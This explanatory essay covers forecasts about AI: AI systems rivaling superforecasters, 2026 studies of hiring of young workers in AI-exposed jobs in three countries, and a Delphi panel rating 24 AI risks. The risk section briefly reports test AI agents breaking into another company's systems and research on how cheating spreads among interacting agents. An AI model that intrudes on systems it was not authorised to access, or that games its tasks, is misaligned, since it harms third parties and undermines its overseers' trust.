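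In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen's forecast looks much better than Silver's. By July 2026 the institute's analysis suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The Metaculus Cup is a better test in this respect, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. An AI won it for the first time in September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

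### Jobs for young workers

Most forecasts about a benchmark score can be checked once the score is published, but economists can argue for years about whether AI caused a change in employment. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a forecast cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). To score it in 2030, someone will have to decide which jobs count as entry-level and estimate how many there would have been without AI.

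Generative AI is already in wide use. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used it at the start of 2026. Yet three studies from 2026 disagree about what has happened to young workers in the jobs most exposed to it, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do:

| Country | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
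|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
| France | Permanent hires at ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 8% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, late 2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It finds that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for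 higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Part of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The gap can also widen when young people move from exposed jobs to other jobs, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose 500 young people work in exposed jobs and 500 in other jobs, and 50 move from the first group to the second. The groups now number 450 and 550, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. With the actual changes of −11% and +10%, two groups of 500 would become 445 and 550, or 995 people in all. This is one way a large gap can be consistent with the paper's other main finding of no widespread displacement across the economy.

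The French pattern is similar. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that about 600 of the 6,000 firms in the Banque de France's study used AI intensively. Compared with other firms, these hired young people less, but their total employment did not fall significantly. Fewer young people in exposed jobs also left permanent posts, so turnover slowed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* adds that the difference between more and less exposed jobs was 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties and 3.8 for those over 50. The economists did not measure how intensively firms used AI until early 2026, long after hiring had begun to diverge, so they can't establish the cause.

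In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs that AI threatens least. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* quotes study co-author Tahsin Mehdi, who lists tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth among the other possible causes of the decline. Hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

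The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The Canadian group includes teenagers, while the American one begins at 22. Employment, permanent contracts and hiring rates can also move separately. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) measured unemployment and found no significant rise among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

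None of this shows whether Amodei's forecast will prove right. If the American gap kept growing by four points a year, it would reach about 35% by May 2030. But Todd's experience with FrontierMath is a reason not to trust a straight-line projection, and the gap doesn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. A forecast of "a 15% to 25% gap in the ADP data in June 2026" could be scored today, but it would interest a graduate looking for work much less than Amodei's.

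### A Delphi panel rates 24 risks

When good data don't exist, researchers can collect experts' judgements and try to improve them. In a Delphi study, each expert gives ratings and reasons, reads the other experts' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. Suppose one expert rates fraud as a minor risk because she is thinking of a single shop, and another rates it as severe because he is thinking of a whole country. By reading each other's reasons, they can discover that they were answering different questions. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others by reputation.

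Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three such rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each of 24 risks, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new protections specific to AI and one in which they take pragmatic measures.

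Without new measures, the five worst risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another), weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the measures, five risks still exceeded 10%, including inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

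These figures are less alarming than they sound because of how a catastrophe is defined. It means either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which values a death at $100,000. An expert thinking about money could therefore reach the top of the scale much sooner than one thinking about lives. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for deaths and damage may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move individual risks across the 10% line.

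The experts seem to have disagreed more about how bad the harm would be than about whether it would occur. They put substantial probability on both the middle and the top of the severity scale. On average, they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). If 100 experts had rated that risk, this interval would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so some must have answered close to zero and others well above 40%. Competitive dynamics had the same average severity, 3.49, but a 16.6% chance of a catastrophe, so the ranking of the risks depends on which of these two measures is used. Experts also struggled to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, because the scale described only harm to people and institutions.

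Risks from interacting agents were not among the panel's worst five, nor among the five that stayed above 10% with better protection. This is weak reassurance, because the panel gave its ratings months before OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems and before Vaid measured how cheating spreads. Rating risks one at a time also works badly for interacting agents, because one event can fall into several categories. If a group of agents copies a cyberattack from one member, that event belongs under weapons, dangerous capabilities and interaction. The study's categories already overlap.

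The ratings can still help a regulator decide where to look first. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They thought users and the public were most exposed, while developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies had most of the responsibility for acting. A bank could use the list to find risks that its own assessment had missed. But it couldn't multiply the probabilities by its assets to get an expected loss, because Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

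Nobody can check these forecasts before late 2030, and even then only the scenario closest to what governments and companies did will be testable. The ratings also don't give one clear overall forecast. If the 24 risks were independent, the ratings for the scenario without new measures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. If they were all different descriptions of the same few events, the chance could be as low as about 22%. Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the 89% figure but very weak evidence against the 22% figure.
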